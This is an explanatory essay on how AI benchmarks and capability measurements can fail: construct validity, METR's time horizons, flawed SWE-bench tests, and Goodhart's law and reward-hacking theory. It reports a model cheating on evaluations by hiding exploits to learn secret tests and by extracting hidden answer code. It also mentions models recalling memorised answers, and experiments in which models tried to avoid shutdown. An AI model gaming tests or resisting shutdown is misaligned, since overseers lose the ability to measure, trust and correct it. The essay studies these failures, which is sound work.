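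Jacobs and Wallach describe a failure of this kind, reported by Human Rights Watch, in Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit. The system calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages received in a one-month period starting from the date they applied. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could have both payments in the same period, and the system would treat £2,000 as their monthly wage and reduce their benefit. The error was the assumption that a one-month period contains one month's pay, since both payments were real and the addition was correct. That assumption plays the same role as W in the turnstile.

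Language-model benchmarks follow the same steps. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K as an example. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school maths word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the correct one. To treat the percentage of correct answers as a measure of reasoning, a user has to assume that models get problems right by reasoning and wrong because they reason badly. The first part of that assumption would be false for a model that had memorised the answers.

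Everyone agrees on what it means to enter a zoo, which is what the turnstile counts, but people hold several conflicting views of what fairness is. Jacobs and Wallach therefore describe fairness as an essentially contested construct. They argue that disputes over which formula measures fairness are often disputes over which view is right. No data can settle which view is right, and they want people to debate the values openly instead of through the mathematics.

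### Testing whether a score measures its construct

Researchers cannot compare a score directly with the construct it is meant to measure, so they assess construct validity through indirect evidence. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, summarises Jacobs and Wallach's seven-component scheme, in which validity is a matter of degree and depends on context. Four types of validity are especially useful for evaluating AI scores.

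Content validity is the extent to which a test covers all the relevant parts of the construct. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Because students may not use calculators, the questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A benchmark made only of these questions leaves out arithmetic with large or awkward numbers, so a high score is poor evidence about that part of mathematical ability.

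If two tests measure the same construct, their results should agree, a property called convergent validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, cites a case in which the results disagree. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that explicitly unbiased language models still form biased associations. An overseer who used only the explicit test would report that such a model was unbiased. The disagreement does not show which test is wrong, and the two may measure different things that people call "bias".

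Discriminant validity, the converse, means that a score should not depend heavily on abilities the test isn't meant to measure. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 21.1 percent of benchmarks required answers in a structured data format such as JSON. A model that solves a reasoning problem but misplaces a bracket may get no credit, and its reasoning score then partly reflects formatting ability. Bean and colleagues recommend testing formatting separately and letting the model try again, so that evaluators can distinguish formatting failures from reasoning failures.

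Predictive validity is how well a measure predicts later outcomes. COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool used in American courts, rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from one to ten, using measures such as criminal history and drug involvement. One test is whether people with higher ratings reoffend more often. But as Jacobs and Wallach point out, the tool's documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. This definition misses people who commit crimes without being caught and includes innocent people who are arrested. The same conduct can also lead to more arrests in neighbourhoods that police patrol more heavily. COMPAS could therefore predict arrests well and still be a poor measure of who commits crimes.

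### A review of 445 benchmarks

To find out how often benchmark developers deal with these problems, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, dated 2018 to 2024. They narrowed these to 2,189 with a keyword search, then to 522 with the language model GPT-4o mini. Twenty-nine experts read these 522 papers, kept the 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark, and answered a set of questions about each.

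Reviewers of benchmark papers found that 78.2 percent of the papers defined what they were measuring. They considered 52.2 percent of those definitions widely agreed and the rest contested, so only about 41 percent of all the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Definitions in alignment benchmarks were often contested because these benchmarks measured concepts such as "harmlessness".

Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query from a plain-English request. Another 28.5 percent used only constructed tasks, such as questions about what the characters in an invented conversation believe. In 12.3 percent, all the questions came from readily available datasets. This threatens content validity because the questions were not chosen to represent the construct.

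Only 53.4 percent of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 35.2 percent compared the benchmark with others that measure something similar, the first step in testing for convergent validity. To compare results, 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

These figures depend on the reviewers' judgement. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect (a mean kappa of 0.524). This makes small differences between categories unreliable, but does little to weaken the broad finding that many papers give little or no evidence for what their scores mean. The review also covers only what authors reported, so a benchmark whose paper gives no evidence of validity may still be a good one, though its users have no way of knowing.

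### Why several measures can agree and still be wrong

When no single measure is adequate, the standard remedy is to measure the same construct in several independent ways. Bean and colleagues note that benchmarks that combine different measures can be useful in such cases. Combining measures tends to cancel out the errors specific to each one, but it does not remove an error they all share.

Suppose several benchmarks measure the harmlessness of a group of models. For model x, the score on benchmark j is

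M_j(x) = V(x) + c(x) + u_j(x),

where V(x) is the model's harmlessness in the intended sense, c(x) is an error that all the benchmarks share, and u_j(x) is an error specific to benchmark j. Assume that these three quantities vary independently from model to model, and that V and u_j each have a variance of 1.

If there is no shared error, any two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.71 with V. If the shared error has a variance of 2, the correlation between two benchmarks rises to (1 + 2) / (1 + 2 + 1) = 0.75, while each benchmark's correlation with V falls to 1 / √4 = 0.5. The benchmarks agree more closely even though each is less accurate. As more benchmarks are averaged, the correlation between the average and V approaches 1 if there is no shared error, but with this shared error it can never exceed 1 / √3, or about 0.58.

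A mistaken definition can produce such an error. Three benchmarks, on chemical weapons, fraud and self-harm, might all count a refusal as the harmless answer. A model that refuses almost everything would then do well on all three, and a model that tells a distressed user how to get help could lose marks on the self-harm benchmark. The benchmarks use different questions, perhaps written by different teams, but in all three c(x) is each model's general tendency to refuse.

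A test of discriminant validity could expose this fault. If harmlessness scores rise with the rate at which models refuse ordinary questions about cooking or tax, the benchmarks are probably measuring refusal. But someone has to suspect refusal before they can test for it. *Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes a related conceptual argument. It separates how a system represents the physical world in data from how its designers encode human goals, and argues that when both are at fault, fixing one is not enough. If all the benchmarks define harmlessness as refusal, adding more of them improves the data about a model but leaves the goal unchanged.

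Either of two measures of landing could release the A320's spoilers: the load on the main landing gear legs or the speed of the wheels. Each condition, however, had to be met on both legs. When the aircraft came down on one leg, both measures failed because they shared a definition of landing that did not cover this case. The flight recorder also contains the height above the ground from the radio altimeter, which stayed within two feet of zero from the first touchdown onwards. Height does not depend on how the weight is spread between the legs, but it would not be a sufficient test by itself, since an aircraft skimming just above the runway would give almost the same reading.

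## How the definition of success changes a capability measurement

The A320's designers had to define a landing in terms that a computer could detect. People who measure AI models' capabilities have to define a solved task the same way, and changing that definition can greatly change a widely quoted number. METR's time horizon illustrates this because METR publishes each step of the calculation and in June 2026 reported what one model would score under three definitions of success.

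### How METR calculates a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it should succeed half the time. Length is the time a skilled person needs to complete the task, which is usually several times what the model needs. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person succeeds in an hour and another in four, the length is two hours. When METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate.

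The model then attempts each task six times, and METR labels each attempt a success or a failure. Most of the labelling is automatic. METR also uses language models, keywords and manual checks to search the attempts for reward hacking, and several human reviewers decide whether to change the labels of suspicious attempts.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the labels. In a March analysis of the method, METR (2026) gives the formula as

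p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))),

where p is the probability of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. The fitting procedure finds the h and β that make the recorded labels most probable. It has no other information about the model, so if reviewers change the labels, the horizon changes too.

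### A worked example with invented numbers

The formula is easier to use when rewritten in terms of odds, the ratio of successes to failures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β(ln h − ln t).

The log-odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of task length, and the horizon is the task length at which success and failure are equally likely.

Suppose an evaluator runs a model 100 times on 2-hour tasks and 100 times on 32-hour tasks. The model succeeds in 80 of the short runs and 20 of the long ones, so its odds of success are 4 to 1 and 1 to 4. Even odds lie midway between these on the logarithmic scale, so the horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, is √(2 × 32) = 8 hours.

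Now suppose that in 40 of the 80 failed long runs, the model's answer was correct, but it had copied the answer from a file that the evaluator expected it to leave alone. If the evaluator relabels those runs as successes, the success rate on long tasks becomes 60 percent, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The line is now much flatter:

β = (ln 4 − ln 1.5) / (ln 32 − ln 2) ≈ 0.354

ln h = ln 32 + (ln 1.5) / 0.354, so h ≈ 101 hours.

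| Treatment of the 40 disputed runs | Success on 32-hour tasks | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| All count as failures | 20% | 8 hours |
| Evaluator discards them | 33% (20 of 60) | 13 hours |
| Half count as successes | 40% | 17 hours |
| All count as successes | 60% | 101 hours |

The model's behaviour is identical in every row. Its 80% horizon also stays at 2 hours, so someone who used only that stricter figure would miss the change. The 50% horizon rises sharply in the last row because the model now passes more than half of the longest tasks, and the evaluator has to extend a shallow line well past them to find where the success rate falls to 50%. Ten more successes on the long tasks would move the 50% horizon to about 2,500 hours.

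### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) faced this choice when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows, "rather than solving the task within the expected evaluation constraints". In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

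| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard practice) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

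If runs in which the model cheated count as failures, the time horizon measures how well the model completes tasks within the rules, given its tendency to break them. This may underestimate what the model could do, since a model that steals an answer might have been able to work it out. If those runs count as successes, the horizon measures how often the model can get a run marked correct by any means, which partly depends on how well METR secured its test environment. Discarding the cheating runs would give a fair estimate of honest ability if the model cheated at random. But if it cheats more often on tasks it cannot otherwise do, the remaining runs make it look more capable than it is. For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding the cheating runs also left no data for several informative long tasks.

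The best way to score cheating depends on what the overseer wants to know. An overseer deciding whether to let the model write software unsupervised has good reason to count cheating as failure. But if the worry is that the model could break out of a restricted environment, the overseer would want to know that it had found a working exploit, and recording the run as a failure would hide that.

The choice also affects comparisons between models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview, which had scored at least 16 hours. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both. Because models cheat at different rates, no treatment of cheating affects them all equally. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that on CheatBench,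 a test from the Center for AI Safety, the probability of cheating ranged from 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 percent for Grok.

METR's definition needs interpretation, because "expected" constraints include some that nobody wrote down. METR says that the exact wording of task instructions, and the prompts in the software that runs the model, can influence cheating rates. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's creators, told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep the behaviour under control. In documentation for GPT-5.6 Sol quoted by Transformer, OpenAI partly attributes the model's unwanted actions to "interpreting user instructions too permissively". Some runs that METR labelled as cheating may therefore reflect a disagreement over what an instruction left open, although that explanation is strained for runs in which the model hid exploits in its submission.

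### The effect of having few long tasks

The horizon would be uncertain even if everyone agreed on what counts as solving a task. The interval of 5 to 40 hours assumes a single definition of success, and its width comes mostly from the small number of tasks. METR's (2026) January update includes 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five tasks are 16 hours or longer. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. No task is longer than 30 hours, so the figures of 71 and 270 hours are extrapolations.

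The shape of the fitted curve also affects the measurement. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very easy tasks. Such failures are extremely unlikely under the standard curve, so the fit becomes shallower to accommodate them. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved.

The human times are another source of error. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual times are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. It also leaves out people's failed attempts when it averages their times. The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that accounting for these attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, as expected from an error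 that affects all models alike, because multiplying every horizon by 1.4 leaves the doubling time unchanged. A growing tendency to cheat would change the doubling time, since it would affect newer models more.

The time a task takes people also may not measure how difficult it is for an AI, which is a question of construct validity. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

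More long tasks would narrow the interval under each definition of success. They would also limit how much the estimated horizon depends on whether extracting the answer from hidden source code counts as solving the task, though they could not settle that question. Suppose the evaluator in the invented example had also run the model 100 times on 128-hour tasks, and the model had passed only 10 percent of those runs with every disputed run counted as a success. Fitting the curve to all three task lengths would then give a horizon of about 22 hours instead of 101.

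### Judging a threshold without a reliable number

METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for managing severe risks from its models. Other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, together with the long-term trend in AI capabilities, suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. METR therefore did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

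This reasoning needs only a rough idea of the model's ability, provided the threshold is well above it. But it would work less well for a model that departed sharply from the trend, which is when an overseer would most need a direct measurement. In its earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR reported a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and found that it broadly agreed with manually scored tasks, other benchmarks and METR's own impressions of the model. METR had no reliable horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol that other evidence could support in this way.

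Much of that evidence also came from the company under evaluation. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

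### Tests that reject correct work

Other benchmarks also depend on how success is defined. Counting cheating as success overstates a model's ability, and a badly written test can understate it by rejecting correct work. In 2026 OpenAI found many such tests in two popular programming benchmarks.

SWE-bench takes real problems that users reported in open-source Python projects, along with the tests that programmers wrote when they fixed those problems. A model sees the report and the code but not the tests, and the problem counts as solved only if the model's changes pass all the tests. The original tests had known faults, so in 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of progress.

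OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of those 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4 percent).

In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One problem was to make a diagram-drawing tool read Python's type hints (notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds). The tests tried to import a function called get_annotation, a name that the original programmer had chosen but the problem description did not mention. A model that fixed the tool but gave the function another name would fail. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked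 for work that the problem description did not request. For example, a programmer had fixed three faults in a mathematical function at once, and the description covered only one of them, but the tests checked all three.

OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4 percent figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty problems are 16.4 percent of the full 500. If no one could pass them, a perfect programmer would score at most 83.6 percent, and the best model had already reached 80.9 percent.

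Some models could pass the faulty problems because they had seen the answers in training, so passing reflected memory more than programming skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one, the tests required a parameter called edit_only that the description did not clearly ask for, and in its written reasoning the model recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. All the leading models that OpenAI examined could reproduce either original fixes or specific details of problem descriptions.

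OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. The best pass rate on those tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's later audit of this benchmark, in which an automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents inspected the code and ran the tests, and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken (27.4 percent of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers examined each flagged task, and their review put the number at 249 (34.1 percent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

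Some of these faults raised scores instead of lowering them. For 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, the main fault engineers chose most often was "low-coverage tests", which let incomplete work pass, compared with 4.1 percent in the agents' review. If 27.4 percent of tasks were broken, a model that failed them all could score at most 72.6 percent. A model that scored 80.3 percent must therefore have passed more than a quarter of the broken tasks, whether through weak tests, lucky guesses or memory, so adding 30 points to its score would not correct it.

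OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models' failures are the benchmark's fault, although it also published evidence that one of its models had benefited from memorised answers. The gap of 49 tasks between the two reviews shows that finding a broken test takes judgement, such as deciding whether a competent programmer could have inferred a missing requirement from the surrounding code. METR's tasks had similar problems. In its January update, it removed 15 tasks and revised 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the task was easy to reward-hack or the scoring was wrong.

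### Work without an automatic test

Even a correct and secure test covers only what a program can check. METR says that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work and that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. Code that passes every test might be so badly organised that a colleague would refuse to use it.

OpenAI defines success differently for its own researchers' work, as an agent completing a real task without human help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 agents did so for 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. The rate ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing code for the systems that run finished models. On these figures, the success rate falls below half for tasks far shorter than the 11.3 hours that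 METR calculated for GPT-5.6 Sol.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such data that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. The data support caution about those forecasts, but they do not show that METR's measurements are wrong, because both the tasks and the definition of success differ. METR says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do eight hours of an experienced employee's work.

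METR has since moved closer to that kind of work. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the evaluations and considered none of them useful.

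## How optimisation widens the gap between measure and meaning

A measure can be slightly wrong for years without doing much harm if people only read it. Problems start when someone uses it to choose or train a system, because a high score can come from good performance or from an error in the scoring, and choosing the highest scores favours both.

Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's answers exploits a flaw in an automatic grader and scores higher than any honest answer can. An auditor who grades one random answer has a 0.1 percent chance of finding an exploit. A developer who generates 1,000 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one has a 63 percent chance of keeping an exploit (1 − 0.999^1000). With 5,000 answers, the chance is over 99 percent. The grader is equally accurate in all three cases. Training has a similar effect and also makes the model more likely to produce exploits.

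*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes the flaws to compression. A score reduces many qualities to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can receive the same reward. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that compression alone does not make reward hacking inevitable, because a single number can rank the options for a particular task perfectly. Hacking also requires a score that omits or mismeasures something and an optimiser that can exploit the error.

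### The four variants of Goodhart's law

The general observation is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described it in monetary policy in 1975. The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguished four mechanisms behind it, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises.

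| Variant | Why choosing by the proxy fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal | A basketball team drafts players on height alone and gets some who are tall but play badly |
| Extremal | The relationship changes at extreme values | Two tablets work better than one, but fifty are lethal |
| Causal | Raising the proxy does not raise the goal, although the two are correlated | Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative |
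| Adversarial | Someone with a different aim manipulates the proxy | A university rejects its best applicants to appear more selective |

The regressional variant is often mild. Suppose each model's score is its true value plus a gap in meaning, and the two are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Across all models, the average gap is 0. Among models that score 4, the average true value is 2 and the average gap is also 2. Selecting for high scores does find better models, but their scores overstate how good they are. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this variant is the easiest to deal with, because someone who knows how unreliable the proxy is can discount high scores, in this example by halving them. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because the relationship between score and true value changes outside the range in which anyone has checked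 it.

### A worked example with 100 units

An invented example shows how a proxy can fail at the extremes. An agent divides 100 units of effort between two things people want, a and b. The true value is √a + √b, so more of either is better, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. The proxy counts only √a.

| a | b | Proxy (√a) | True value (√a + √b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 84 | 4.00 | 13.17 |
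| 25 | 75 | 5.00 | 13.66 |
| 36 | 64 | 6.00 | 14.00 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 64 | 36 | 8.00 | 14.00 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

Moving a unit from b to a always raises the proxy, but it raises the true value only while a is smaller than b. If people had always allocated between 16 and 36 of the 100 units to a, the proxy and the true value would have risen together across all the records. An agent trained to maximise the proxy allocates all 100 units to a, and the true value falls below any in those records.

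In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained language models against a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. As training went on, the predicted reward kept rising, while the true score peaked and then fell. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that this "true" score came from another fixed reward model that stood in for human judgement, so applying the result to deployed systems requires a further inference. Pan and colleagues (2022) built flawed rewards by hand for nine settings, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five.

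### Proxies that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that under certain conditions, optimising an incomplete proxy always ends in a loss. In their model, people care about L attributes of the world, but a robot's proxy includes only J of them (J < L). Utility rises with each of the L attributes, and the proxy with each of the J. Limited resources force trade-offs between attributes, and each attribute has a lowest possible value. The robot keeps raising the proxy towards the highest value it can reach, or without limit if no highest value exists.

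The main assumption is that, for every utility level u, the possible states of the world worth at least u to people form a compact set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worth less than u. This property often comes from diminishing returns, as in the √a + √b example. Under this assumption, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, the robot eventually reduces people's utility to u or less, however low u is and whichever incomplete proxy it optimises.

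To see why, consider the state with the highest proxy score among states worth at least u. The robot can still take a little from an omitted attribute and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes. The new state has a higher proxy score, so it must be worth less than u. Whatever optimisation method it uses, a robot that keeps raising the proxy eventually exceeds the first state's score, and every state with a higher score is worth less than u.

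The size of the loss depends on how far the omitted attribute can fall. In the √a + √b example, the true value never goes below 10 because b cannot be negative. The theorem also does not specify when the harm begins, and a fixed proxy may be useful for a long time first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, total utility rises at first, then levels off and falls quickly. The same eventually happens with every other pair of attributes.

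Updating the proxy regularly can avoid the loss. At each update, a person chooses the attributes with the highest "sensitivity", the utility gained per unit of resources. At a = 36 in the worked example, giving a another unit adds about 0.083 and taking one from b subtracts about 0.063, so increasing a proxy that counts only √a also raises the true value. At a = 64 the figures are reversed, and increasing the same proxy lowers the true value. Someone who checks often enough can stop the agent at a = 50, where the true value is highest. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in general, a proxy made of the most sensitive attributes guarantees improvement near the current state, and a person can replace it before the agent moves too far.

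This guarantee requires the robot to change the world slowly compared with how often people update the proxy, and not to interfere with the updates. The robot must also avoid wasting resources, because if it destroyed a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, it would do harm before anyone could react. The person doesn't need a complete formula for what they want, but they must know which attributes matter most at each moment, which includes noticing when something missing from the proxy has become scarce. If the robot can also hold omitted attributes constant, updates that pair the most and least sensitive attributes lead to the best possible state.

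### When a proxy is hackable

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied where optimisation ends up, but a developer may also want to know whether a higher proxy score could ever mean a worse result along the way. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

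where J is the total reward that a policy can expect. Moving from π to π′ then looks like an improvement but makes matters worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic (worth 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (worth 2). A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot can only clean a room or leave it uncleaned. Choosing rooms with a higher proxy score then never lowers the true value, although some choices with different true values get the same proxy score.

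That safety is lost once the robot can act at random. One policy might clean only the attic, on six days out of ten, while another cleans only the kitchen, every day. Their proxy values are 0.6 and 0, but their true values are 0.6 and 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if a set of policies contains an open set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so favours no policy over another. Containing an open set means roughly that an agent can adjust its probabilities slightly in every direction and stay within the set. The result covers the set of all policies, the set of those within any fixed distance of the best, and the set of those that act almost without randomness. Considering only policies with nearly the highest score therefore does not avoid the problem.

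The theorem doesn't cover finite sets of policies, such as the robot's eight possible choices of rooms. Skalse and colleagues concluded that a finite set always has an unhackable proxy whose ranking differs from the true reward's. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this holds only if the policies don't all lie on a single line. If the robot can only choose between cleaning the attic on two, five or eight days out of ten, every reward that isn't constant ranks the three options in the same order as the true reward or in reverse.

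*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also extends the argument to an agent that has the correct reward but a mistaken model of its environment, similar to the false domain assumptions in the turnstile and aircraft examples. On large sets of policies, such an agent's predictions will almost always rank some pair of policies in the wrong order. For these errors, restricting the agent to a finite set of policies does not guarantee a safe alternative.

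The original result shows that improving the proxy is not guaranteed to be harmless, but it does not mean that harm will occur. Skalse and colleagues write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking", and accept that their definition may be too strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable even if the only misranked policy is one that training would never find. In their example, a dishwashing agent is very unlikely to solve climate change by accident, so it hardly matters that its reward would undervalue doing so. The proof assumes a finite environment and a reward that depends only on the current state and action.

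### The case for a limit on optimisation

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that developers must limit how far they optimise general-purpose AI, because nobody can tell in advance where optimisation starts to cause harm. The paper says that training never produces a model that fully satisfies its objective, and that the objective never fully matches the developer's goal. Strong optimisation turns these gaps into harm. A capable agent would then resist correction, and people could lose control of it permanently.

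The claim about training rests on a standard decomposition. A trained model falls short of the ideal because it cannot represent the ideal function exactly (approximation error), because its training data are finite (estimation error), and because training stops before finding the best available version (optimisation error). Optimisation error can be negative when measured on new data, because stopping training early often helps a model deal with unfamiliar cases. The paper therefore isn't quite right to say that none of these terms can be negative, and so that any one above zero is enough to make the model fall short. The model still falls short whenever there is approximation error, since no amount of training can then make it ideal. But the decomposition does not show that the shortfall is large or harmful.

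Two other papers analyse mathematically how optimising a measure can harm the goal. Both treat the measure M as the goal G plus a discrepancy ξ, and examine what happens to G among the highest values of M. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) mostly assumes that ξ is independent of G. What happens to G then depends on the tails of the distributions of G and ξ, meaning how often extreme values occur. Height has a thin tail, since nobody is twice as tall as the average person, while wealth has a thick one.

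If the goal G and the discrepancy ξ are both normally distributed, and so have thin tails, the effect is very weak. At a correlation of 0.99 between the measure M and G, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's approximation implies that M remains informative until someone selects roughly the top one in 50 billion. If ξ follows a power law with a thicker tail than G's, M and G become negatively correlated among the top scorers. For thick-tailed discrepancies at the same correlation, their rule of thumb is to select no fewer than the top 14 percent.

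Independence is a strong assumption, because a proxy's errors often depend on what it is measuring. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop it in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. When G and ξ are both normal and G varies more, pushing M higher still raises G without limit, even though the correlation between M and G falls towards zero. They call this case "benign". In another of their examples, the discrepancy is thick-tailed and tends to be largest when the goal is small. The expected goal then falls to zero as M rises, and it falls faster if the tail is thinner. This complicates the suggestion in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that relative tail thickness is the main factor. Majka and El-Mhamdi have no result for thick-tailed goals without independence.

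*Take Goodhart Seriously* acknowledges that the proofs cover only particular distributions, but still calls harmful over-optimisation a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI, because a proxy leaves many aspects of behaviour unconstrained and the discrepancy can grow along any of them. This is a reasonable concern but not a proof. The paper also says that nobody can observe the discrepancy's tail, in which case nobody can tell whether it is thick.

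The loss of control also depends on instrumental convergence, the assumption that agents with very different goals will tend to preserve themselves, acquire resources and resist changes to their goals, because doing so helps with almost any goal. The paper cites early signs from controlled experiments, including models that tried to avoid shutdown. Those experiments show that the behaviour can occur, but not that stronger optimisation makes it the normal result.

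In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a related argument about an agent that knows its environment and perfectly maximises a fixed reward that depends only on outcomes. They assume that optimising an arbitrary reward leads to a nearly worthless world, while acting without any knowledge does little damage, as when a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network falls over. Under these conditions, a designer can avoid catastrophe only by conveying an impractically large amount of information about what people want, or by limiting the agent's abilities. With the right limit, the agent is useful as well as safe.

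The result does not apply directly to an agent whose reward people keep correcting, or to one that is far from a perfect maximiser. It does support the view that more optimisation of a fixed proxy can be worse than less. *Take Goodhart Seriously* proposes stopping training early or limiting model size, but it gives no way to decide how early or how small.

### Staying close to familiar behaviour

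One way to limit optimisation is to let a system improve its score only while its behaviour stays close to behaviour for which people know the proxy works. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) developed this approach in *Correlated Proxies*. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the goal in the behaviour the designers have in mind, which the paper calls the base policy. To count as a proxy under their definition, a measure must correlate positively with the true reward under that policy (r > 0). Reward hacking occurs if the optimised policy earns less true reward than the base policy.

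In one traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers, and the aim is to minimise commuting time. Average speed is a good proxy for this under normal driving. When the researchers trained the cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the entrance ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the researchers could not have found this failure in normal traffic data.

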